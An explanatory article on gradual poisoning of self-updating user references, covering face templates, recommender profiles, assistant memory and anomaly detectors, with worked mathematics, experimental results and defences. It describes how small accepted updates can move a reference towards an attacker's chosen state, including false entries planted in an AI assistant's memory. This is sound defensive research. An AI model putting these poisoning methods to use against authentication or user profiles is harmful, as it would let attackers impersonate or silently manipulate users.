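# Gradual adversarial drift in continuously updated user models

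## What is a continuously updated user reference, and why is it updated?

A user reference is the stored description of one person against which a computer system compares or interprets new input. Examples include the face template on a phone, the taste profile behind a video service's suggestions, and the notes an AI assistant keeps about its user. Many systems update this description during use to keep it current, mostly without asking anyone to confirm the change. An outsider who can get false input past the system's checks can therefore alter the description a little at a time. Adversarial drift is the movement of a reference towards a state that an outsider has chosen, through updates that each pass those checks.

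According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, the iPhone's face recognition adapts by itself to growing facial hair or make-up, but a bigger change, such as shaving off a full beard, requires the passcode before the phone updates its face data. A viewer who takes up woodworking after two years of watching football clips would like the video service to adjust within days, but people don't report new hobbies, so the service has only the viewing history to go on. Someone who changes jobs expects an assistant to stop drafting emails for the old employer. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, describes a background process that draws on past conversations and rewrites what the assistant has stored. For example, a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past trip after its date passes.

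A face template is a set of numbers, so a system can compute the distance between two faces. An assistant's memory is largely text, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between "works as a teacher" and "works at a museum". For that reason, the clearest definitions and the oldest measurements come from biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by body or behaviour. The field's standard term for updating a reference is *biometric reference adaptation*, which the ISO vocabulary quoted in AKIT's entry for the term defines as "automatic incremental updating of a biometric reference".

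### The update cycle

The cycle begins with enrolment, the first and usually supervised capture of data, from which the system builds the reference. When new input arrives, the system compares it with the reference and applies an acceptance test to decide whether the input belongs to the person. An update rule then determines whether, and by how much, the new data changes the reference. The system uses the revised reference for the next comparison, and the cycle repeats for as long as the person uses the system.

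Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, built a simple face verifier. To enrol a person, the system converts ten images of them into points in a space of facial features and stores the average of those points, the centroid. When someone later claims to be that person, the system measures the distance *d* between the new image and the centroid and computes a match score of 1/(1 + *d*). A perfect match scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance grows. If the score reaches an acceptance threshold, the system lets the person in. If it also reaches a second, usually stricter update threshold, the system averages the new image into the centroid.

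That last step is called template self-update, in which the system adds a new biometric sample to the template because it judged the sample a match, with no outside confirmation. Designers can avoid this by supervising updates, and *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) distinguishes supervised from unsupervised updating. A passcode typed after a doubtful match provides some supervision. But in *Template update algorithms and their application to face recognition systems*, Orrù (2021) explains that adaptive systems generally collect only the enrolment data under supervision and gather all later data during ordinary operation.

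Unverified data therefore enters between the acceptance test and the update. The only evidence that the new image shows the right person is its resemblance to the reference, which the image will then change. Other systems have even less evidence. A recommender often treats all activity on a logged-in account as the account holder's, whoever was using it. Assistants take in an even wider range of data. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources that memory can draw on, and much of the email in a mailbox was written by other people.

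### Why a fixed reference fails

A system could avoid all this by never updating. How badly that works depends a good deal on the person and the trait.

Ageing lowers adults' face-matching scores slowly. Schulz, Funk and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ*, photographed participants repeatedly over more than two and a half years at a German test centre and compared each new picture with the first. On a scale from 0 to 1, one commercial algorithm's scores had dropped by about 0.009 on average in the first year and by about 0.016 in the third. Genuine matches averaged 0.99, and the team considered 0.755 a realistic acceptance threshold, so an ordinary adult would have stayed far above it. Scores varied more from day to day than over the whole period. Scores from open-source algorithms fell more steeply, and Schulz and colleagues still recommend periodic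 re-enrolment or some form of adaptation. However, their pictures were taken in a photo studio with fixed lighting, and the long-term analysis used neutral expressions and no glasses. Phones work with much worse images, and beards, glasses and bad light are probably stronger reasons than ageing to update a phone's reference.

*Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (2024), which uses images of children collected over eight years, found a noticeable fall in correct acceptances, especially when more than four years had passed since enrolment.

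Behaviour changes faster than faces do, sometimes in unexpected ways. Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi (2012) studied people's typing rhythm as they entered a password over several sessions in *Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric Systems*. With a fixed reference, the system refused real users less often over time because they had got used to typing the password. It also accepted more impostors, apparently because the impostors had practised too.

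A face drifts gradually from its stored template, but a stored fact such as "lives in Leeds" becomes wrong as soon as the user moves. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's older saved memories tended to become incorrect or irrelevant. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that accuracy over time on OpenAI's internal tests rose from 52.2% with the 2025 system to 75.1% with the 2026 one, which still leaves many outdated answers. An update rule that accepts only small changes suits an ageing face but would never record a new job.

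The remaining alternative is to re-enrol people periodically. Giot and colleagues object that this takes time and operators. Orrù adds that a human supervisor can hardly tell which of many pictures best represents someone whose appearance varies, and calls the procedure invasive, expensive and time-consuming. Automatic updating is popular largely because it requires nothing from the user.

### The errors at the gate and the errors in the update

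Any test that separates a user from everyone else makes mistakes of two kinds. The false accept rate is the number of impostor attempts the system accepts, divided by all impostor attempts. The false reject rate is the number of genuine attempts it refuses, divided by all genuine attempts. Suppose a tester runs 500 impostor attempts and 200 genuine ones against a face verifier and counts the mistakes at three thresholds (the figures are invented):

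| Threshold | Impostors accepted | False accept rate | Genuine users refused | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 of 500 | 10% | 2 of 200 | 1% |
| 0.6 | 20 of 500 | 4% | 8 of 200 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 5 of 500 | 1% | 24 of 200 | 12% |

Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate. At 0.6 both rates are 4%, so the equal error rate is 4%. This figure is useful for comparing systems, but an operator can choose a different threshold. A bank might prefer 0.7 and accept complaints from users who are wrongly rejected.

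An update rule can make the same two kinds of mistake, but the effects last longer. It can accept a false update, which adds someone else's data to the reference, or reject a genuine change, which leaves the reference out of date. Giot and colleagues measure both. Their impostor update selection rate is the share of impostor samples included in the update, and their genuine update miss rate is the share of genuine samples left out. A system that never updates scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. If the verifier in the table used 0.7 as its update threshold, 1% of impostor samples would enter the reference and 12% of genuine samples would be left out.

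That 12% is worse than it sounds because the genuine samples most likely to fall short are those taken after the person has changed, which are the most useful for updating the reference. Giot and colleagues name this as the main drawback of self-update, which cannot pick up genuine samples that differ too much from the original reference. In an extreme case, Biggio and colleagues set each person's update threshold high enough that no impostor in their validation images would reach it, and found that for most of their 40 participants the system then made no updates in normal use.

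Loosening the rule lets in more impostor samples. In the typing experiments, most methods that admitted fewer impostor samples missed more genuine ones, and vice versa. One design did reasonably well on both measures, though it was never the best on either, by keeping two references for each person. One reference dropped its oldest sample at every update, and the other kept every sample. A miss rate of zero is not ideal either, because some genuine samples are too noisy to be worth keeping.

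A user reference can drift away from its owner even without an attacker. If the system mistakenly updates the reference with an impostor's samples, it becomes more likely to accept further impostors. The reference can also become outdated if the system misses genuine samples as the person changes.

Published error rates are a limited guide to the risk of attack. Apple says the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone with Face ID is less than 1 in 1,000,000 for a single enrolled appearance. Schulz and colleagues found 24 wrong matches in about 6.1 million comparisons between different people, all between identical twins. These figures cover people who present their own faces without trying to fool the system, so they do not measure the chance of success for someone who chooses the input deliberately. They also describe the reference as it was when tested. If later updates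 move it, its false accept rate can change too, especially for the person it has moved towards.

### Poisoning, and what an attacker may want from it

Someone who gets in by holding a photograph up to a camera has fooled the system once. If the system doesn't learn from the event, its reference stays the same, and the person will need the photograph again next time. Poisoning corrupts the data a system learns from, so the effect outlasts the input that caused it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists poisoning separately from "evasion", its term for deceiving a trained system through its input.

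An attacker may deceive the verifier in order to change its stored template. In the experiments of Biggio and colleagues, the attacker shows the camera a series of fake faces, each of which has to deceive the verifier. The aim is to make the stored template match the attacker's own face, so that the attacker no longer needs a fake.

Encrypting the reference does not prevent poisoning. Apple's *Facial matching security* explains that Face ID data stays encrypted and available only to a protected part of the phone's hardware, which is a good defence against someone who wants to read or overwrite the file. A poisoner does neither of these things. *Biometric Backdoors* points out that the attacker instead gets the system to modify the template through the update procedure its designers built.

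Some attackers want to be accepted as the user, which is the aim Biggio and colleagues studied. Others may want to lock the user out, which only requires moving the reference away from its owner, in any direction. *LOPA*, a study of poisoning attacks on self-updating fingerprint systems, found that the rate at which the system accepted the rightful fingers fell by 42.86% on average. With a single averaged template, successful impersonation also tends to lock the owner out eventually, because one average cannot stay close to two dissimilar faces.

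An attacker may also want to change what the system does for the user without the user noticing. This doesn't require logging in as the user. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as location and dietary preferences, to formulate web searches, so a false entry about either could change which restaurants the user hears about. Recommenders are vulnerable to the same kind of attack because their whole output depends on the profile. False accept and false reject rates don't capture this harm, since the system has correctly identified its user throughout.

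### Why the drift is gradual

An attacker whose face looks nothing like the victim's cannot update the reference with it directly, because the update rule would reject it. A slower attack is possible because the system compares each new sample with the current reference, which earlier samples have already shifted.

Suppose a reference is the average of ten samples, and the system accepts any new sample within a distance of 1 from its centre. The system rejects a sample at 1.05. It then accepts one at 0.9 in the same direction, which has a weight of one tenth and so shifts the centre by 0.09. The sample at 1.05 is now only 0.96 from the centre, so the same rule accepts it. The rule limits the size of each step but not their total, so the centre can drift without any check failing.

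Some systems update both the reference and the threshold a sample must meet to be added to it. The standard self-update algorithm that Orrù describes adds each batch's passing samples to the person's stored set, then re-estimates the threshold from the enlarged set. Samples admitted earlier therefore help determine what the next sample must resemble and how closely.

A designer could instead compare every sample with the original enrolment, which would keep the reference near its starting point. But the system would eventually reject an owner who has aged or a typist whose rhythm has changed. Mattukat and Lichter (2026), in *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns*, raise the same problem for behavioural profiles that adapt to their users, and ask how a system can distinguish legitimate gradual change from a gradual, intentional attempt to deceive. Both can reach the update rule as a series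 of small steps, each close enough to the previous one to be accepted.

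## How far can many small accepted updates move a reference?

A rule that limits each step but not the total doesn't determine how many steps an attacker needs, or whether the owner's own data will pull the reference back in the meantime. Both questions have exact answers for a model from network security that is simple enough to work out by hand. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies programs that learn what normal web traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything unusual. Such a program has no single user, but it updates itself in much the same way as the face verifier of Biggio and colleagues.

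### A mean and a radius

The system stores *n* points and uses their mean as the centre of a sphere of radius *r*. It accepts a new point inside the sphere and includes it in the mean, while a point outside raises an alarm and changes nothing.

The attacker wants the system to accept a target outside the sphere, such as a malicious web request. The attacker can add data but can't edit or delete stored data. Kloft and Laskov also assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current position of the centre, since a defence shouldn't depend on keeping its workings secret. Someone attacking a stranger's face template would usually know less, so these results are close to the worst case.

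Displacement is the distance the centre has moved from its starting position towards the target, in units of *r*. If the target starts three radii from the centre, the displacement must be two for the edge of the sphere to reach it.

### When every new point comes from the attacker

An accepted point can lie at most *r* from the centre. A point at that distance in the direction of the target moves the mean furthest toward it, by *r* times the point's weight in the mean. Kloft and Laskov prove that repeating this step is the attacker's optimal strategy, at least when the system keeps all its data or makes room for new points by the simplest method described below.

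If the system keeps everything, the weights shrink. The first attack point is one of *n* + 1 points and moves the centre by 1/(*n* + 1) radii, the next moves it by 1/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* attack points the displacement is

1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*) ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*).

Because the bound is logarithmic, the maximum displacement grows slowly with the number of attack points, which helps the defender. Solving for *i* shows that a displacement of *D* takes at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) points, so the number required grows exponentially with the distance. Kloft and Laskov credit this result to Nelson and Joseph (2006) and give their own proof.

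Many systems don't keep everything, though. Suppose the system always holds *n* points' worth of data and makes room for each new point by removing one point's worth of the current mean. Each new point then has a weight of 1/*n*, however many came before it, and after *i* attack points the displacement is *i*/*n*. The ten-sample reference in the earlier example follows this rule, with each new sample counting for one tenth.

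With *n* = 100, the two formulas give the following numbers of attack points:

| Displacement wanted (radii) | System keeps all data (at least) | System keeps a fixed 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | 50 |
| 1 | 172 | 100 |
| 2 | 639 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,909 | 300 |
| 5 | 14,742 | 500 |

The choice of rule makes little difference when an attacker wants to move the reference by half a radius. Moving it two radii takes about 639 points under one rule and 200 under the other, and the gap widens quickly at larger distances.

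Discarding a random old point gives the same *i*/*n* on average, and Kloft and Laskov consider discarding the oldest point no safer. They also simulated replacing the stored point most similar to the new one, which preserves the variety of the collection. With 100 stored points in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions, the displacement still grew linearly. The centre moved about as slowly as it would if the system kept everything when there were few dimensions, but faster than *i*/*n* when there were many. This rule therefore looks like a poor choice for descriptions of faces and tastes, which usually have many dimensions.

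### The same weight serves the owner and the attacker

Keeping all data is much safer, but Kloft and Laskov argue that it defeats the purpose of updating, because a system that never discards old data can hardly adjust to change.

The system that keeps every sample adjusts slowly when its owner changes. Suppose a reference holds 100 samples and the owner's appearance shifts by half a radius and then stays put. In the fixed system, each genuine sample closes one hundredth of the remaining gap, so a tenth of the gap is left after 230 samples. The system that keeps everything needs 900 samples to get equally close, or 9,000 if it already holds 1,000. A phone that learned from 20 unlocks a day would take well over a year to collect 9,000 samples, and the owner may have changed again by then.

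The two effects can't be separated inside this model, because both depend on how much weight the rule gives a new sample, and it weights the owner's and the attacker's samples the same way. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large fixed *n* as a compromise. With *n* = 1,000, an attacker needs 2,000 points to move the reference two radii, but the reference also needs about 2,300 samples to absorb the owner's half-radius change. Both numbers are ten times those for *n* = 100.

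### When the owner supplies data too

The analysis so far assumes that only the attacker is using the system. Usually the owner is using it too, and the owner's data pull the centre back.

Suppose a share *v* of the new points comes from the attacker and the rest from the owner, in random order. Suppose also that the owner's data stay centred on the starting position and that the system accepts all of them. If the displacement is currently *D*, an attack point moves the centre forward by 1/*n*, and a genuine point moves it back by *D*/*n* on average. The backward pull grows as the centre moves away, until the two balance:

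*v* × 1 = (1 − *v*) × *D*, which gives *D* = *v*/(1 − *v*).

The average displacement climbs towards this value and never exceeds it, so an attack that needs a larger displacement fails "even with an infinite effort", as Kloft and Laskov put it. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the centre by about 0.053 radii. A 10% share allows 0.11 radii, a half share allows one radius, and two radii require two thirds of all the data. With *n* = 100 and a 5% share, the centre covers half of its possible distance in the first 73 or so updates, and the attacker gains very little by continuing after that.

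This guarantee is much stronger than the logarithmic bound, which grows slowly but without limit. It also applies when *n* is fixed, so the system can still follow genuine change.

This guarantee applies only to averages, however. Kloft and Laskov checked it with simulated data, using *n* = 100,000 and a 5% attacker share over 500,000 updates. With that many stored points, a single run stays close to the average. Personal references are far smaller. For *n* = 100 and the same share, their variance formula gives a standard deviation of up to about 0.075 radii, which is more than the 0.053 the attacker gains. At that size, ordinary variation in the owner's own samples can move the centre further than a 5% attacker does, which makes adversarial drift hard to notice.

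The displacement depends on the attacker's share of the data, and a large share is much easier to reach when the data comes from one person than when it comes from a busy website. Supplying 15% of the requests to a site with millions of visitors takes a great deal of traffic. If the reference belongs to one person who produces 20 samples a day, three or four false samples a day are enough. The share can also change over time. Kloft and Laskov point out that their protection needs a constant supply of honest data. If the owner leaves an account unused for a month, every update in that month may come from the attacker, and the displacement grows as *i*/*n* again.

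### Resetting when false alarms rise

The calculation above assumed that the system accepts every genuine point, however far the centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov admit that this is artificial. As the sphere moves, some of the owner's points fall outside it, and the system discards them. Those points can no longer pull the centre back, so the attacker supplies a larger share of the points the system learns from, and the centre moves faster.

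Their remedy uses the refused points as a warning. A false alarm here is a genuine point that the system refuses, which in biometrics would be a false reject. The operator sets a limit *a* on the share of genuine points that may fall outside the sphere. When the share exceeds *a*, the system reloads an earlier, safe version of the reference and stops updating for a while. With this protection in place, the average displacement is at most

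(*v* + *a*(1 − *v*)) / ((1 − *v*)(1 − *a*)).

If *a* is zero, this reduces to *v*/(1 − *v*). Under the more realistic assumption of a 0.5% limit, the maximum for an attacker with a 5% share rises only slightly, from 0.053 radii to 0.058.

Such a strict limit would be hard to use in a personal system. A face verifier that rejects its owner 4% of the time in bad light needs *a* set above 4%, or it will reset constantly. At 5% the maximum roughly doubles, to 0.11 radii, which is still small. The larger difficulty is measuring the false alarm rate, which requires knowing which of the refused points were genuine and having enough of them for a reliable estimate. Kloft and Laskov propose holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until the estimate is good enough, and then applying the whole batch. That works for a server with heavy traffic, but one person who unlocks a phone 20 times a day,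 at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, produces only one false alarm every ten days.

### What if the owner changes?

Kloft and Laskov's limits all assume that honest data stay centred on the starting point. This may be roughly true of web traffic over a few days, but updating a user model is meant to make that assumption unnecessary, because a person's behaviour can change.

Suppose the owner's data shift to a new centre *m* radii towards the attacker's target. If the system still accepts all the owner's data, the same balance of pushes and pulls gives a displacement of *m* + *v*/(1 − *v*). The attacker still contributes only *v*/(1 − *v*), but the total can now be any size. An operator who sees only that the centre has moved by half a radius can't tell how much of the movement was genuine. There are also mathematical limits on how well any test could separate the owner's movement from the attacker's.

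The reset also works against an owner who changes quickly. The system starts rejecting their genuine samples, the false alarm rate passes the limit, and the system reloads the safe version, which describes the owner as they used to be. An operator could raise the limit to avoid this, but a higher limit also lets an attacker move the reference further before a reset.

Kloft and Laskov (2012) state two further conditions in the journal version of *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. The starting reference must come from clean data only, and the radius must stay fixed. They keep the radius fixed partly because attackers could also poison a radius that adjusted automatically. The standard self-update algorithm that Orrù describes adjusts its threshold as it runs, so these limits don't cover it.

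### How the limits did on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their predictions on 2,950 harmless web server requests recorded at a German research institute and on 69 malicious requests, of 20 kinds, that they generated with a standard security-testing tool. The system represented each request by the three-character sequences in it.

In the first test the attacker controlled all new data. The system stored 250 requests, and its radius was wide enough that only one harmless request in a thousand would fall outside. It used the rule that replaces the most similar stored point. The displacement grew linearly, as predicted, at roughly half the rate of *i*/*n*. Every attack succeeded without overwriting more than 35% of the stored points (fewer than 90 requests), and a few succeeded without overwriting any.

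These attacks succeeded so quickly because their targets were close. With 1,000 stored requests, the malicious requests lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the sphere. The formula *v* = *D*/(1 + *D*) converts each distance into a critical traffic ratio, the smallest share of traffic the attacker must supply to succeed. These ratios ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, and for 15 of the 20 kinds they were between 13% and 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov think that buying so much traffic on a prominent site would cost most criminals more than the attack is worth. But they don't consider this sufficient protection by itself, because it provides no response to an attack in progress.

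Kloft and Laskov then simulated the attack with the highest calculated ratio. The formula put its critical share at 15.2%, and in the simulation the attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the data and succeeded at 16%. That is a close match, although they report this comparison for only one kind of attack. In a related test, they measured how much poisoning raised the false alarm rate and concluded that a limit of 0.5% would let the system run without bothering its operator needlessly.

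The theory therefore seems reliable where its assumptions hold, but even a small displacement can be harmful. In the same experiment, an attacker with a 10% share could move the centre by at most 0.11 radii, which was enough for five of the 20 kinds of attack. Whether a displacement is dangerous depends on how close the nearest harmful target is. For a face template, that would be how much the attacker already resembles the owner.

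### Boiling frogs

Other researchers tried gradual poisoning on systems that are harder to analyse. They named the attack after the story of the frog that jumps out of hot water but stays in a pot that warms slowly.

*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies programs that monitor traffic on the main links of a large network. PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the few directions in which normal traffic varies most, and the detector flags traffic that varies in other ways. An attacker can add junk traffic so that the detector treats a particular kind of variation as normal. Adding it gradually took much less junk and only moderately more time. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that even small attacks can undermine a detector that otherwise works well. The group's companion paper, *ANTIDOTE*, covers both the attacks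 and defences against them.

In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues attacked network coordinate systems. These systems give each computer a position on an imaginary map, where the distance between two positions predicts how long a message between them will take. File-sharing programs can use the map to find nearby partners. Each computer keeps adjusting its position based on the positions others report, so an attacker can mislead them by lying about its own. Earlier researchers had proposed filters that discard suspicious reports. Chan-Tin and colleagues tested three of these defences against attackers who shifted their reported positions by a small amount each time.

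One filter discarded reports that were statistically unlike earlier ones. The team tested it on a worldwide research network of several hundred computers. With no attackers, the map's predictions were typically wrong by less than 15%. When 5% of the computers sent false reports, the typical error reached 57% after 14 hours, although by then the affected computers had contacted each attacker only about ten times. The filter stopped the attack when the team made each step very large, but small steps did about as much damage to the protected network as random false reports had done to an unprotected one.

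Another defence added trusted computers, which learned what normal errors look like by communicating only with each other. In simulations where 20% of computers sent false information, the network split into two groups, and a computer ended up on average 2.2 times as far from the other group's centre as from its own. The map's typical error didn't change, so an operator who watched only that usual measure of accuracy would have missed the split.

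The remaining defence used seven other computers as witnesses to check each reported position. The system accepted the position if the error was within tolerance for at least four of them. When 15% of the computers lied, the network again split, by a factor of three, and no check failed. Witnesses that tolerate small errors will also accept small lies, so adding more with the same tolerance wouldn't help much.

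In the centroid model, an attacker who supplies 5% of the data can shift the centre by only 0.053 radii, yet 5% of the participants did much more harm here. This is probably because the honest computers in this system also move. One that accepts a false report moves a little, then truthfully reports its new position to others, which move in turn. The honest data drift along with the map, so they no longer pull it back towards the original. Something similar could happen with a recommender if people mostly watch what it suggests and it then learns from what they watch.

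Chan-Tin and colleagues conclude that no system that rejects bad input by statistics or reputation can secure network coordinates. Their three tests can't establish a claim that broad. They believe two other, untested defences would also fail because these work in similar ways. But their underlying argument is harder to dismiss, because any system that judges new input by recent history has the same weakness as the ten-sample reference.

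### Detectors that were harder to move

Some systems have resisted gradual poisoning better. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied detectors that raise an alarm when the readings from an industrial plant's many sensors don't fit together. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a shorter code and then tries to rebuild it. Because it learned from normal data, it rebuilds normal readings well and strange ones badly, so a large mismatch signals an attack. It retrained regularly on new readings that had raised no alarm, so an attacker could try to poison it with false readings that didn't raise one.

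Kravchik and Shabtai used recordings from a small research water treatment plant in Singapore and chose ten attacks in which someone falsifies a sensor. In one, the sensor reports a low water level so that the pumps overfill the tank. The attacker tried to retrain the detector gradually until it accepted the false reading. This looked hopeless with the attacks at full strength, so Kravchik and Shabtai weakened them, but still succeeded with only four of the ten. Giving the detector two more related sensors to compare stopped three of the four, and lowering the alarm threshold stopped the other.

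They suggest that the physical relationships between readings protect these detectors. The water level in a tank depends on the flow into it, so a false level has to agree with a flow reading that the attacker doesn't control. A simple average contains no such relationships. They also think the network's small size helped, because it had few parameters that an attacker could shift without spoiling its results on normal data.

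The finding didn't hold up well when Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai returned to the same plant with seven attacks in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2021). With the simpler of their two methods, six of the attacks now succeeded in every configuration they tried, and the seventh succeeded only when the detector examined very short stretches of data. The studies differed in several ways. For example, the team now simulated each attack on clean recordings, because the original ones don't include the true readings during an attack. It is hard to say which change made the difference, and the 2020 result shouldn't be taken as evidence that neural networks resist poisoning in general.

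The remaining obstacle for the attacker was time, since many of the attacks needed a long series of false readings, often more than the detector's entire training data. In tests on artificial signals, the researchers found that an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept almost anything, within a limit set by the network's design. Its last layer could produce only values between −1 and 1, so no amount of retraining could take it beyond that range. This limits the total drift rather than the size of each step. Because normal readings lay between −0.5 and 0.5, it still leaves some room for genuine change.

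Three adjustments made the detector harder to poison:

- Lowering the alarm threshold forced the attacker to use more false data, and some attacks then failed. On the plant's recordings, the threshold could go as low as 0.05, from a default of 0.2, before false alarms appeared.
- Examining longer stretches of data had a similar effect in most cases. It slightly reduced the detector's ability to find ordinary attacks, from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831 on a scale where 1 is perfect.
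- Running two detectors side by side, one looking at short stretches and one at long, meant that the attacker had to mislead both. On artificial signals, an attack that took eight poisoning samples against the short-stretch detector and five against the other took 62 against the pair.

None of these defenses makes poisoning impossible, but the pair of detectors worked far better than either alone, and it doesn't require a stricter threshold. The researchers tested the pair only on artificial signals and with one of their two methods, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

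Recorded datasets are also limited as a test because they can't react. In a working plant, a false water level makes the controller open or close valves, which changes other readings. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, therefore added a simulated chemical plant whose controls respond to the false readings. They still describe their attacks as effective, but stress that such a plant is much harder to poison, since its reactions can expose the false data or weaken their effect. A user reference seldom has this protection, because no physical law links a person's taste in films to their taste in food, and real interests can change, as when a football fan takes up woodworking.

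## What have experiments on biometric template updating shown?

A face template has no related physical measurements, such as pump or valve states, that could expose a false reading, so the centroid results should apply to it fairly directly. Biggio and colleagues tested this in 2012, in what they believed was the first study to point out the weakness in adaptive biometrics.

The dataset contained 2,400 pictures taken with an ordinary webcam, 60 for each of 40 people, from two sessions about two weeks apart with different lighting and expressions. Of each person's 60 pictures, ten formed the reference, ten were used to set the thresholds, and 40 were used for testing. The acceptance threshold let in about 1% of impostor attempts.

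Each person then played the attacker against each of the other 39, making 1,560 pairs. The attacker submitted a series of inputs that lay between the two people in the space of facial features. Biggio and colleagues only simulated these inputs. They assumed that the attacker knew the victim's stored template, both thresholds and the update rule, and that the victim supplied no data during the attack.

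### Ten to twenty samples

The first update rule tested kept the reference at a fixed size, so each new sample had a weight of one tenth. Most attacks replaced the victim's reference with the attacker's own after 10 to 20 samples. Each sample moved the reference by a tenth of the distance the update threshold allowed, so the two faces in those pairs must have started roughly one to two times that distance apart.

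An attacker doesn't need to replace the template completely to be accepted, though. After five samples, the system accepted the attacker's undisguised face in 10% to 20% of attempts, and after ten, in close to 50% for most victims. In the one attacker-victim pair the study describes in detail, full replacement took 20 samples, but the attacker's acceptance rate had already reached 40% after ten. Biggio and colleagues focus on these early figures because they doubt that an attacker could often make more than ten attempts without being caught.

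Owners would have noticed little at first, because the system accepted them about as often after five false samples as before the attack. After ten, it accepted most owners much less often and was more likely to accept the attacker than the owner.

However, even without an attack, the verifier rejected several owners more than half the time, partly because their pictures varied so much. The exact percentages probably don't carry over to better systems.

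The second update rule kept all data. Under this rule, full replacement took many more samples, as the theory predicts, and the attacker's acceptance rate was lower at each stage. The rate still rose significantly within the first few samples because the two rules hardly differ over short distances.

Biggio and colleagues repeated the experiment with five enrolled pictures per person instead of ten. The attacks reached almost the same acceptance rates under both rules with half as many samples.

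### What if the attacker knows less?

*Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) relaxes the worst-case assumption that the attacker knows the victim's exact template. It reports that the attack can also succeed when the attacker knows less, when the system stores several templates for each person, and when the system uses other methods to compute the match score.

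*Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) describes an attacker with less knowledge, who doesn't have the stored template but does have a picture of the victim, perhaps from a social network, that is similar enough to pass the update threshold. The attack then takes longer. In the paper's example with one attacker and one victim, it takes 14 false samples, compared with nine in a similar full-knowledge example in *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Russu, 2017). In both examples, the attacker had a high chance of getting in about halfway through.

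Storing several templates mainly helps the owner. Russu describes a simple update rule for such systems, which replaces the stored template most similar to the new sample. An attacker needs to take over only one template to gain access, and the others still match the owner. Roli and colleagues note that the owner is therefore less likely to be locked out than with a single averaged template. This also removes the most obvious sign that something is wrong.

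All of this work comes from one group at the University of Cagliari and describes much the same attack. The later publications add details, but they aren't independent confirmation.

### Modern face networks

The Cagliari group's 2012 verifier used principal component analysis, but neural networks now recognise faces far better than that method. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic of the University of Oxford attacked systems built on the neural networks FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50. Before any attack, the systems' equal error rates were between 0.9% and 3.0%.

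The Oxford team took its pictures from a public dataset and tested 1,000 random pairs of attackers and victims. Each template started with ten pictures of its owner. The system kept every sample it accepted, using the same threshold for acceptance and updating because, according to the team, current products generally do this to keep up with changes in their users. The attacker had one picture of the victim but not the stored template. An attack counted as a success once the system accepted more than half of the attacker's own undisguised pictures.

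The team tried three ways to compare a new picture with the stored samples. Two measured its distance, either to the average of the stored samples or to the nearest one. The third used a one-class support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary around the stored samples. Each method had two versions, one that weighted all stored samples equally and one that gave recent samples more weight. The ranges below cover the three networks, and the number of attempts includes those the system refused.

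| Comparison method | Success after 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Average, recent samples count more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Nearest sample, equal weights | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Nearest sample, recent samples count more | 86–98% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Support vector machine, equal weights | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
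| Support vector machine, recent samples count more | 10–13% | 49–63% | 71–80% |

The nearest-sample method fails so quickly because every stored sample has its own acceptance region. Adding a false sample at the edge of what the system accepts moves an average of ten pictures by only one eleventh of a radius. In a nearest-sample system, the same sample becomes the centre of a new region, which immediately extends acceptance a full radius further towards the attacker, however many pictures of the owner are stored.

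Giving recent samples more weight also helped the attacker in most cases, as the theory would suggest. With an average, it raised the attacker's success rate after three attempts from at most 20% to at least 55%. With the support vector machine, however, the success rate after ten attempts was somewhat lower when recent samples had more weight.

An attacker who can write directly to the training data has less need to work gradually. In *Fishy Faces*, Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues undermined a FaceNet-based authentication system by adding a single crafted image to its training data. The attackers in *Biometric Backdoors* lack this access, so every sample they add has to pass the update rule.

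### Why the owner may not notice

In the Oxford experiments, the system kept accepting its legitimate users almost as often as before. By contrast, *Biometric Backdoors* reports that in the Cagliari group's 2013 experiments, the false reject rate had risen above 40% after five false samples and above 90% after ten.

The Oxford team attributes most of the difference to two design choices. The 2013 system enrolled people with five pictures and discarded old samples to make room for new ones. In the version Roli and colleagues describe, the reference is the average of the latest five accepted pictures, so after five false samples none of the owner's enrolment pictures remain. The Oxford systems started with ten pictures and discarded nothing, so after ten false samples half of the stored pictures still showed the owner.

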